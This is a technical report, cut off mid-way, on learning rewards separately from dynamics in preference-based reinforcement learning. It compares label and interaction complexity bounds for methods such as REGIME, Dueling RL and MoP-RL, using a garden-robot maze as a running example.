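# Learning Rewards Separately from Dynamics to Save Human Feedback: The Argument and Its Limits

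## What must an agent learn, and which part has to come from people?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Somebody has to define that reward, but for many tasks nobody can write it down as a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at examples of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer, and a second learner fits a reward to their answers. People answer slowly and usually want to be paid, so researchers look for ways to ask them fewer questions. One proposal starts from the fact that the agent has to learn both how its surroundings respond to its actions and what people want from it, and only the second has to come from people.

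### A robot in a garden maze

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. One example is a robot in a hedge maze of 25 squares, some planted with flowers and one holding a charger.

The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves in the four directions. The dynamics, also called transitions, give the probability of each next state after an action in a state. Here, a move into a hedge always leaves the robot where it is. Any other move succeeds nine times in ten, and the tenth time the wheels slip and the robot stays put. The reward is a number for each state and action. Suppose the owner's wishes give a reward of 3 for reaching the charger, which ends the episode, −1 for each step on a flower bed, and 0 for everything else. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a rollout is one run of that policy.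 The horizon is the maximum number of steps in an episode, perhaps 20.

The formal definition that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive late. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and not on how the robot got there. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward over the horizon H:

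$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

That expectation depends on both unknowns. The dynamics determine which squares the robot is likely to pass through, and the reward determines how much passing through each one is worth. A robot that knew both could compute its best route before moving.

The environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, but a task designer has to craft the reward, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out. The robot can learn that hedges stop it by driving into one, but it can drive over the flowers all day without learning that the owner minds.

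### From a preference label to a reward

A preference label records which of two clips of behaviour a person judged better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such labels to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their clips lasted one to two seconds. The person could also call a tie. If the person declined to compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

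Turning answers into a reward takes some assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through hidden strengths: each item *i* has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Set each clip's strength to the exponential of its total reward R, and the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B becomes

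$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Suppose that in clip A the robot goes round the flowers and reaches the charger, for a total of 3, and in clip B it crosses two planted squares on the way, for a total of 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that the owner picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 times in 100, and treats the other 12 as noise. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players is used to estimate each player's chance of winning.

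The reward model, a learned function that scores states and actions, starts out with the wrong numbers. Training corrects them by lowering the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

$$L=-\sum\big[\mu\log P(A\succ B)+(1-\mu)\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie. If the reward model gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1, a vote for A adds 0.13 to the loss, while a vote for B adds 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two totals is P − μ, so a vote for A widens the predicted gap slightly (the slope is −0.12), while a vote for B narrows it much more (the slope is 0.88).

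The prediction depends only on the gap between the two clips' total rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero. Doubling both totals raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98, so the reward model also has to learn how consistently people choose. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps every prediction from rising above 0.95, however large the gap.

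### What a step costs and what a label costs

The robot can learn a dynamics model without human judgement, because every move it makes produces an example of the form (state, action, next state). If it tries to go north from some square 50 times and succeeds 45 times, it estimates the probability of success at 0.9. In larger environments, a neural network replaces the counts. It is trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters to make the next states that occurred as probable as possible.

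Labels take people time to produce, and each one carries little information. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired needed three to five seconds for an average query. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured seven to eight seconds in a car-racing game, so 500 labels took about an hour. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if the person may also call a tie. A predictable answer carries less. If the reward model already gives one clip a 95% chance of being preferred, the label provides at most 0.29 bits on average. By comparison, the Atari reward model of 2017 received four images of 84 by 84 pixels at every step, which is far more data than a label provides, although much of it is redundant from one moment to the next.

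People also supply far less data than the environment does. Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents for 50 million steps using 5,500 human labels. Each label compared two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tested learning the dynamics from preference labels too. It kept the Bradley-Terry formula but replaced each clip's total reward with the log-probability that the dynamics model assigned to the clip, so a label meant "this one is more realistic". It took about a million labels to reduce the error to what ordinary training reached with 1,000 transitions. This equivalence is rough, since on one of the four games, a sliding-tile puzzle, the million labels gave a far lower error than the 1,000 transitions. The comparison also favours the labels, because a program that knew the true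 dynamics supplied them all without error. At four seconds each, a million human labels would take more than 1,100 hours.

Nobody has to judge transitions, but someone may still have to collect them. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained their dynamics model on 600 episodes of the car-racing game that they had played themselves, with no rewards attached. If each episode lasted about half a minute, the length they report for play inside the learned simulator, playing them took about five hours, compared with one hour of labelling. They assume that such recordings would already exist in a real application, which is reasonable for a firm with years of driving logs but less so for a new robot.

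Labels do not always cost much more than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run took about $25 of computing and about $36 of labour for 5,000 labels, with workers paid the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. The labour estimate assumes that anyone can judge a two-second clip of a video game. It would be higher if doctors had to compare courses of treatment.

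### Two costs that papers often run together

Once an agent has a reward, it can look for a good policy in two ways. A model-free agent acts in the real environment and adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how much reward will follow each action, directly from what happens. A model-based agent first learns a model of the dynamics and then tries out actions in it. Researchers call a dynamics model a world model when it can generate whole imagined episodes. "Model-free" refers only to the dynamics, so an agent can have a reward model and still count as model-free, as the agents of Christiano and colleagues did.

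Model-based learning saves real experience by replacing many real rollouts with imagined ones, though the imagined ones can be wrong. How much the saving matters depends on the environment. For comparison, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a model-free agent on the game's true reward by letting it drive in the game itself, and it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before reaching its best score. In a simulation, those steps only use computer time, but with a real car they would be unacceptable.

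Feedback complexity is the number of human labels needed to reach a policy of a given quality, and interaction complexity is the number of episodes in the real environment needed to reach it. A method can be low in one and high in the other. The Atari results of 2017, for example, took only a few thousand labels but tens of millions of steps.

Many papers report only feedback complexity or only the number of environment interactions, and readers can't tell which from the word "efficient" in a title. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) aim to minimise both but emphasise efficiency in environment interactions. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) claims faster policy training and fewer preference labels. Christiano and colleagues write that they cut "interaction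 complexity" by roughly three orders of magnitude, meaning interaction with people, which this report calls feedback complexity. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names only one algorithm with theoretical guarantees on both, but Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) supply another in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Reducing the number of steps an agent takes in its environment can also increase the number of comparisons people must make. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) compares two such guarantees, each for reaching a policy within ε of the best. One requires fewer steps by a factor of about H/ε, where H is the horizon, but more comparisons by a factor of about S/H, where S is the number of states. For a maze of 400 squares, with a horizon of 20 and an ε of 0.1, this means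 200 times fewer steps but 20 times more comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each step and each comparison costs.

Even the label count only approximates human effort. In the car-racing experiments, a quick rating of a single moment took 1.7 seconds, less than a quarter of the time a preference label took, so a method that used more labels could still have required less human time.

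### Three senses of separation

To say that a system "separates" reward from dynamics can mean three things.

An agent can learn dynamics and rewards from different data, training the dynamics model on transitions and the reward model on labels. For example, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that fits the dynamics to a fixed set of recorded trajectories, then uses preference queries to learn the reward. The paper's bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one is therefore a sum of two terms. One shrinks with more recorded transitions and the other with more labels, so under that bound, extra labels cannot make up for too little transition data.

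Learning rewards separately from dynamics can mean that the two learners update at different times or rates. Zhan and colleagues collect all their exploratory trajectories before anyone answers a question, so labellers never have to wait for the agent. Christiano and colleagues also let their learners run asynchronously, but their system had no dynamics model, so the two learners were the reward model and the policy.

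Separate learning can also mean that the reward and dynamics models share no network weights. Liu and colleagues use two networks, each with its own dataset and loss. Sharing weights is also common. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that dynamics models often predict the next state and the reward together.

A system may have one kind of separation without the others. The dynamics-aware reward model of 2024 learns from labels, and it also learns from unlabelled experience by predicting how its internal representation of the situation will change. The two sources of data stay separate, but they train shared weights. The older algorithms that Zhan and colleagues set out to improve have separate reward and transition models, but in every round they collect new trajectories, have people label them and then update both models,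 so the two models share their data and training schedule.

### The argument and the assumption under it

An agent needs both the dynamics and the reward to find a good policy. It can learn the dynamics from unlabelled experience, which nobody has judged, but the reward has to come from people. The case for learning the two separately is that the agent can then use every label to learn the reward, and should need fewer labels in all.

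Zhan and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards of a simple form. The reasoning depends on an assumption, though: that a label carries information about the reward alone. The Bradley-Terry formula has the assumption built in, because once the two clips are fixed, only their rewards affect the answer and the dynamics appear nowhere. Write φ for the parameters of the dynamics model and θ for those of the reward model. The log-likelihood of everything the agent has observed is then a sum of two parts:

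$$\sum_{\text{transitions}}\log \hat P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\;+\;\sum_{\text{labels}}\log \hat P_\theta(\text{label}\mid \text{clips})$$

If φ and θ share no weights, maximising each part separately gives the same result as maximising the whole. In that case, the labels cannot improve the dynamics model, so the agent loses nothing by training that model without them.

Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that people's preferences rest on a hidden reward that attaches a value to each state and action. The owner of the garden robot may not judge that way. The owner may prefer a clip that stops two squares short of the charger because the robot is obviously about to arrive. That preference depends partly on what the owner expects to happen next under the dynamics, so what the agent must learn no longer separates into reward and dynamics.

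## Why can separating the two learners reduce the number of human judgements?

An agent that plans with a learned reward and learned dynamics can misjudge a policy by being wrong about where the policy leads or about how much people want what happens there. These two errors add up, so the agent can reduce each one separately.

### Two errors that add up

For a fixed policy, how far the garden robot's estimate of its total reward can be from the truth depends on the errors in its reward and dynamics models. Let $e_R$ be the reward model's largest error at any state and action. Let $e_P$ be the largest share of probability that the dynamics model puts on the wrong next state at any state and action. For example, if a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, the misplaced probability for that move is 0.01. For simplicity, we assume that every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$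 and ignore discounting.

Now imagine the policy running twice from the same square, once in the real garden and once in the model, with the same luck wherever the two agree. While the real and the imagined robot stand on the same square, their rewards differ by at most $e_R$ per step. At every step they part with probability at most $e_P$. After $t$ steps they have parted with probability at most $t\,e_P$, and from then on their rewards can differ by as much as $R_{\max}$ per step. Adding this up over an episode of H steps gives

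$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\;\le\; H\,e_R\;+\;\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,R_{\max}\,e_P$$

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. With a horizon of 20, rewards of at most 1 and both errors at 0.01, the total reward is at most 20, and the reward model contributes at most 0.2 to the misjudgement and the dynamics model at most 1.9. Doubling the horizon doubles the reward model's maximum contribution to 0.4 but raises the dynamics model's to 7.8.

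The formula overcounts somewhat, because two robots that have already parted cannot part again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects this by tracking the probability that the two are still together, which is at least $(1-e_P)^t$. This lowers the bound from 1.9 to 1.79. The correction matters more over long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99 (an effective horizon of 100 steps), a 1% dynamics error allows a misjudgement of 99 out of a possible 100 under the original lemma and about 50 under the new one.

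Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound exactly, so it cannot be tightened further. In the real environment, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the faulty model, each step has a small chance of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from the way the dynamics model learns rather than from a cleverer analysis of the same error.

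The agent picks whichever policy looks best in its models, so it may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks. Lobel and Parr show that its choice therefore falls short of the best policy by at most twice the misjudgement for one fixed policy.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the lemma as showing that reward errors are mild compared with dynamics errors. This supports separating the two learners, because the agent can reduce the dynamics error, which grows with the square of the horizon, without human judgements.

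Still, the inequality does not prove that separating the two learners saves labels, because it holds for any agent that has both models, regardless of how it got them. Whether separation saves labels depends on how many the agent would otherwise have used while learning the dynamics.

### Exploring before there is a reward

To make $e_P$ small for every policy, an agent has to visit everything that any policy might use, before it knows what is worth visiting. Researchers call this reward-free exploration. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do it, and how much exploration it takes, when the agent can list all its states in a table.

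For each state and each step of the episode, their algorithm creates a reward given only for being in that state at that step. It then runs an existing learning algorithm on that reward until it has policies that get there. In the garden, 25 squares and 20 steps make 500 such tasks. The agent then runs policies drawn at random from the resulting pool and counts the outcomes. After that, it can plan for any reward it is given, and for any number of them, without taking another step in the environment.

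The algorithm ignores states that are almost impossible to reach, because they can hardly affect any policy's total reward. In a garden of this size, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a target of coming within 0.1 of the best policy, it can ignore any square that the robot has less than about a five-in-a-million chance of reaching at a given step. Every other combination of state and action is guaranteed to appear in the data at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as it would under the policy that is best at reaching it, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the garden, that fraction is 1/4000.

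To come within ε of the best policy, the algorithm needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$. Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by S, which is 25 in the garden. This is because an agent with one known reward only has to learn a single number for each action, how good the next state will be on average, whereas an agent without the reward has to learn the probabilities of all S next states.

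Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is usually not the obstacle, because an agent that has visited everything often enough has also seen the rewards. That is true when the environment provides the rewards. If a person has to supply them after every episode, the number of human judgements includes the $S^2A$ factor that comes from learning the dynamics.

Reward-free exploration needs stronger assumptions when an environment has too many states to list in a table. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm for environments whose transitions and rewards are both linear in known features, and a hardness result for the weaker assumption that only the best policy's value function is linear. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (2022) allows non-linear functions but assumes that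 the agent's class of functions can represent the best value function for every reward the agent might later receive.

### REGIME, step by step

Zhan and colleagues built their algorithm, REGIME, on this kind of exploration. They assume that the reward is linear in known features. This means that a list of d known numbers describes each state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights θ. The garden might need only two features, the share of the episode that the robot spends in the flowers and whether it reaches the charger. The owner's wishes are then represented by weights of −20 and 3, which the robot has to learn.

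REGIME starts by calling a reward-free oracle, which is any procedure that explores without a reward and returns a dynamics model of guaranteed accuracy. The method of Jin and colleagues is one example. The model's expected error at each step must stay below a set level for every policy under consideration, but the model may be badly wrong in places that none of these policies is likely to reach.

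Next the algorithm decides which behaviours people should compare. For every policy π it computes $\hat\phi(\pi)$, the features that the policy would collect on average inside the dynamics model. Then it looks for the pair of policies that solves

$$\max_{\pi^0,\pi^1}\;\big\|\hat\phi(\pi^0)-\hat\phi(\pi^1)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

The matrix Σ records the feature differences of the pairs chosen so far. Weighting by its inverse shrinks differences that earlier pairs have already covered, so the search favours pairs that differ in new ways.

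In the garden, the owner might first compare a policy that lingers in the flowers and never reaches the charger with one that goes round the flowers and reaches it. The owner will prefer the second policy, but this does not show whether avoiding the flowers or reaching the charger matters more. The owner might next compare a policy that lingers in the flowers but reaches the charger with one that avoids the flowers but never reaches the charger. This choice requires a trade-off between the two, so it gives evidence about which matters more.

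Σ depends on the features and not on people's answers, so REGIME can choose all N pairs of policies to compare before collecting any labels. It runs each pair once in the real environment, then sends the N pairs of trajectories to people to compare in one batch.

The fourth step fits the weights by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley-Terry formula with each trajectory's total reward written as θ·φ(τ). Adding a constant to every trajectory's total does not change the likelihood, but *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that it does not affect the choice of policy either. With linear rewards the log-likelihood is concave, so a standard optimiser finds the best fit. This may no longer hold when the judgements are richer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses four-way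 comparisons that cover more than one objective, and shows that the fitting problem is then not convex under any preference model that meets its conditions, so its guarantees have to allow for local optima.

Finally, REGIME picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, $\hat\theta\cdot\hat\phi(\pi)$. Any other efficient learning algorithm could do this step with the learned reward.

The dynamics model matters most in the second step. An experimenter comparing drugs can choose which two to test, but the robot can't choose a trajectory directly. It can only choose a policy and observe the result, so to design a comparison between "flowers and charger" and "neither", it has to predict which policies produce those outcomes. Strictly, it needs only each policy's predicted features, $\hat\phi(\pi)$, and Zhan and colleagues give a second version for linear environments that estimates these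 directly from exploratory data, without an explicit dynamics model. In both versions, the agent has to know something about the consequences of its actions before it can ask good questions about them.

### Where the label count comes from

The proof splits the final policy's shortfall into the same two parts as the simulation lemma. If the dynamics were known exactly, the shortfall would be at most

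$$\big(\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\big)\cdot\big(\theta^*-\hat\theta\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\theta^*$ are the best policy and the true weights. An error in the weights hurts only in so far as the best policy and the chosen one differ in the features concerned. If both avoid the flowers, it makes no difference that the robot has the flowers' weight wrong.

The following estimates leave out logarithms and the horizon. REGIME always picks the least-covered contrast between two policies, so after N pairs the remaining uncertainty about any contrast is at most about $\sqrt{d/N}$. The error in the weights, measured on the matching scale, is about $\kappa\sqrt d$, where κ measures how hard the labels are to learn from. Multiplying the two gives a shortfall of about $\kappa d/\sqrt N$. Setting this equal to ε gives $N=\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, which does not explicitly depend on the number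 of states or actions.

Errors in the dynamics add terms that grow with $H^2$ times the oracle's error. The choice of comparisons also relies on this imperfect model, so the theorem requires accuracy higher by a factor of about $\sqrt{Hd}$. Achieving that accuracy takes more trajectories but no more labels.

Zhan and colleagues compare this with Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, whose algorithm is one of those that ask for a label in every round. It keeps every policy that might still be the best, given what it doesn't know about the reward and the dynamics, and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. The agent needs many rounds just to learn the dynamics, and each one costs a label. Ignoring the horizon and logarithms, the two methods need:

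- *Dueling RL*: $(|S|^2|A|d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs of trajectories, and the same number of labels.
- REGIME: $(|S|^2|A|d+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs of trajectories, and $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

Another theorem in *Dueling RL* shows where the difference comes from. When the agent knows the dynamics in advance, the theorem's bound does not depend on the number of states or actions either. The term $|S|^2|A|d$ comes from learning the dynamics while collecting human judgements, whereas REGIME learns them without any.

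### A worked example

The constant κ measures how flat the Bradley-Terry curve can get. Where the curve is flat, even a large change in reward hardly changes the answers, so each answer says little about the weights. Zhan and colleagues define κ as the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$ when x, the difference between two total rewards, lies between −r and r, with r the largest total that a trajectory can earn. Since $1/\sigma'(x)=2+e^{x}+e^{-x}$ for the logistic curve σ, this gives

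$$\kappa=2+e^{r}+e^{-r}$$

Their paper has 2r in the exponents, which does not follow from the definition. In a later section, κ grows like $e^{r}$, and Wu and Sun (2023) use a single r in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. The figures below use the single r.

Take an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. The label counts are in units of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

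| Features d | Largest total reward r | κ | Labels, Pacchiano and colleagues | Labels, REGIME | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.09 | 402,600 | 2,590 | 156 |
| 10 | 3 | 22.1 | 449,000 | 49,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | 405 | 16.8 million | 16.4 million | 1.02 |
| 400 | 1 | 5.09 | 20.1 million | 4.1 million | 5 |

With 10 features and a largest total of 1, REGIME's bound is 156 times smaller, though it would be 45 times smaller with 2r in the exponents. The ratio of the two bounds simplifies to $1+|S|^2|A|/(\kappa^2d)$, so the saving is large when the environment has many states, a few features capture what people want, and the labels are easy to learn from.

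The last row of the table replaces the helpful features with one-hot features, which give every pair of state and action its own weight, so a label about one square gives no information about any other. The ratio then reduces to $1+|S|/\kappa^2$, or about 5. A garden of 25 squares would have a ratio of about 2.

### How much weight the ratio can bear

Both counts are upper bounds, so the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues may use fewer labels than its bound allows. The bound is also uncertain. The paper's main theorem leads to the term $|S|^2|A|d$, but the smaller bound in its abstract would give $|S|^2d$ and cut the ratio from 156 to about 40.

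The comparison also leaves out the horizon, $H$. REGIME's theorem multiplies the number of labels by at least $H^5$, while the largest terms in the theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues correspond to $H^3$ and $H^4$. Including these powers for a horizon of 20 makes REGIME's bound the larger of the two, even in the first row of the table. This does not settle which algorithm needs fewer labels, because the papers scale their features differently and REGIME fits separate weights for each step of the episode. The figure of 156 therefore describes only how the bounds depend on states, actions and features, and is unsuitable for setting a labelling budget.

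It is also a strong assumption that the reward is linear in known features. If someone has already found ten features whose weighted sum captures what people want, they have done much of the work of specifying the task, and the label count leaves out that effort. Most experiments use deep networks, which have to find their features as they learn.

Saturated labels almost eliminate the saving, as the third row shows. When totals range from 0 to 6, a person comparing the best trajectory with the worst picks the best 99.75% of the time. Because the answers are nearly certain, they give little information about whether the gap is 5 or 7. Both algorithms use almost all their labels to learn the reward, so learning the dynamics without labels saves only about 2% of them. Zhan and colleagues describe a variant in which people compare single actions, which replaces κ with a constant that is often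 much smaller.

Careless answers have a similar effect. If labellers answered half the questions at random, the slope of the curve would halve and κ would double, reducing the ratio in the first row from 156 to about 40. If they answered nine in ten at random, the ratio would drop to about 2.5.

Nobody knows how to run REGIME's second step efficiently in general, either. It searches over pairs of policies, and the number of pairs grows very quickly even in small tabular problems. Wu and Sun point out that dynamic programming, the usual way to make planning efficient, does not apply to this search. The theorem covers the number of labels and trajectories but not the amount of computation.

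### Separate phases or selective questions?

Unlike the older algorithm, REGIME learns the dynamics in a separate phase and doesn't collect a label every time the agent acts. Wu and Sun's results suggest that the saving in labels comes entirely from the second difference.

Their algorithms have no separate phase for the dynamics. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and the previous round's policy, producing two trajectories. It then draws pairs of reward models at random from those that fit the labels so far and checks how much they disagree about the difference between the two trajectories. It asks a person only if the average disagreement is above a threshold.

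One of these algorithms, PbTS, does not require the reward or dynamics models to be linear. It updates its beliefs about the dynamics after every round and its beliefs about the reward only after a query. Its bound on the number of queries depends on the complexity of the reward models but not on that of the dynamics models. For a linear reward with d features, the bound is about $\kappa^2d^2$ divided by the square of the threshold. In a long run, the threshold also determines the average shortfall, so the bound depends on κ, d and ε in the same way as REGIME's. The guarantee is weaker in one way, because it holds on average over a known prior distribution of environments, while REGIME's holds with high probability in each environment that meets its assumptions.

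So an agent can learn the reward and the dynamics at the same time without the number of labels depending on the size of the environment. It needs separate data for the two, with transitions from every episode and labels from only some, but it doesn't need to learn them in separate phases. The advantage of separate phases, as in REGIME, is convenience, because people can answer all the questions in one batch and don't have to be available while the agent explores.

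*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) gives a rough estimate of how much choosing questions well can help. Its method also begins with reward-free exploration and then sends people a single batch of questions, but for each question they judge whether one action in one state is good or bad. In a small simulated environment, the agent needed about 70 well-chosen questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, roughly a third of the 200 or so it needed without selection. The experiment covered one toy problem with simulated answers, so the saving may be quite different elsewhere.

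Their theory shows the value of not asking at every step more clearly. The number of questions grows with the complexity of the reward and with $1/\Delta^2$, where Δ is how far the teacher's accuracy exceeds 50%. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time has a Δ of 0.3. One who is right 55% of the time has a Δ of 0.05, so the agent must ask 36 times as many questions. The number of questions does not depend on the required accuracy ε. Rewards are either 0 or 1, so once the agent has classified every action correctly, its reward model is exactly right and further precision requires only more steps. In the simulation, with Δ at 0.05, the agent took about 2,000 steps and asked about 150 questions to come within 0.01 of the best policy.

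### Randomised exploration and batches

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) avoids the search over pairs of policies. Its basic algorithm draws a random reward consistent with its uncertainty about the true reward, then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for that reward. It compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. The randomness makes the policies varied enough to produce informative comparisons.

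This takes about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ labels, again with no mention of the number of states. Compared with REGIME's $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$, it has one factor of κ fewer and one factor of d more, so it wins whenever κ is larger than d. With 10 features and a largest total of 6, where REGIME's saving had vanished, the new bound is about 40 times smaller than REGIME's. With a largest total of 1, it is about twice as large. (The paper's own comparison makes REGIME look worse than it is, because it quotes the number of trajectories that REGIME needs and not the number of labels.)

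Here, too, the agent can take any number of steps between labels, because the inner learning algorithm works on a reward that the agent has sampled itself. But the method needs more interaction with the environment, since each round requires a new run of that algorithm. By the bounds of Jin and colleagues, S runs, where S is the number of states, take roughly as many episodes as one reward-free exploration. An agent that goes through thousands of rounds in an environment with 100 states would therefore do better to explore once and reuse the data. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether their method can work with fewer runs, or with a reward-free oracle in practice.

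Their second algorithm requests labels in batches. It gathers unlabelled pairs of trajectories until the information in them, measured by the determinant of a matrix like REGIME's Σ, has grown by a fixed factor. Then it greedily picks pairs to label, always taking the one that would increase the determinant most, and it may pick the same pair more than once. It stops as soon as the chosen pairs provide as much information as labelling every gathered pair once. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the bound on the agent's losses worsens only by a constant factor.

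The researchers tested these algorithms on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with a program answering the questions according to the task's true reward. They ran the batched algorithm with and without the greedy selection. All the versions performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but the one with selection needed far fewer labels and scored highest. The two batched versions gathered their trajectories in the same way, so the difference in labels came from the greedy selection of questions.

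### Limits that no schedule removes

An agent still needs some labels even when it has nothing to learn about its environment. Wu and Sun quote a lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for contextual duelling bandits, a simpler problem in which every episode lasts one step, so actions have no later consequences. Any algorithm that guarantees a total loss of order $T^{1-\beta}$ over $T$ rounds must, in some instance, request on the order of $T^{2\beta}$ labels. Guaranteeing an average loss of $\varepsilon$ per round therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, so halving the average loss takes four times as many.

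This matches the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the bounds for REGIME and for Wu and Sun's algorithms. Separation can make the number of labels independent of the environment's size, but it can't improve how that number depends on accuracy. Kong and Yang's method avoids the $1/\varepsilon^2$ only because its rewards are 0 or 1 and its teacher is always better than chance by a fixed margin. To keep its losses during learning as low as possible, of order $\sqrt T$, an agent may have to ask for feedback in nearly every round. The pole-balancing results show that an easy problem can need far fewer questions than this worst case.

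An agent incurs further losses when people disagree with one another or their answers drift from the reward it should learn. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies an agent that learns from several such sources, assuming a limit on the total deviation of their answers. It proves an upper bound on the agent's losses and a lower bound that grows in the same way with the number of episodes, the number of sources and the total deviation. The loss due to deviation comes from the labels themselves, so the agent cannot remove it by exploring, however well it learns the dynamics.

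## How does a system that separates them work, and does it need fewer labels?

REGIME is mainly a theoretical result. Liu and colleagues built a working system called MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning). It learns the dynamics before anyone answers a question, and its questions come from imagined rollouts that its planner produces anyway. With the same number of labels, it needed far fewer training rollouts than a model-free method. The experiments did not test whether it could work with fewer labels.

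### Learning the dynamics first

MoP-RL begins by collecting transitions without any reward. In a small maze, the agent took random actions. Random actions may not take a robot arm far from its starting pose, so for harder tasks Liu and colleagues used random network distillation. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are good for familiar states and poor for new ones, so its error can be used as a bonus for reaching new states. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on this bonus alone while the system records every transition. Unlike the tabular method of Jin and colleagues, this approach doesn't guarantee that the data will cover whatever a user later wants.

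The dynamics network takes a state and an action and predicts how the state will change. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted next state, plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')}\big(s'-\hat f_\phi(s,a)\big)^2+\lambda\|\phi\|^2$$

The network predicts a single next state, without probabilities. The garden robot's moves succeed nine times in ten, so the best single prediction is a move of 0.9 squares, which never happens. For a maze seen through images, Liu and colleagues used a video-prediction network instead.

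After this phase, the published algorithm keeps the dynamics network fixed and updates the reward network using labels. The two networks therefore have separate data, training schedules and parameters.

### Questions as a by-product of planning

To choose an action, MoP-RL uses the cross-entropy method, a way of improving guesses in rounds:

1. Draw many action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
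2. Run each one through the dynamics network and add up the predicted rewards, plus a bonus for novelty.
3. Keep the sequences with the highest totals, called the elites.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the elites and start again.

After the last round, the agent takes the first action from the average of the elite sequences, observes the state it actually reaches, and plans again.

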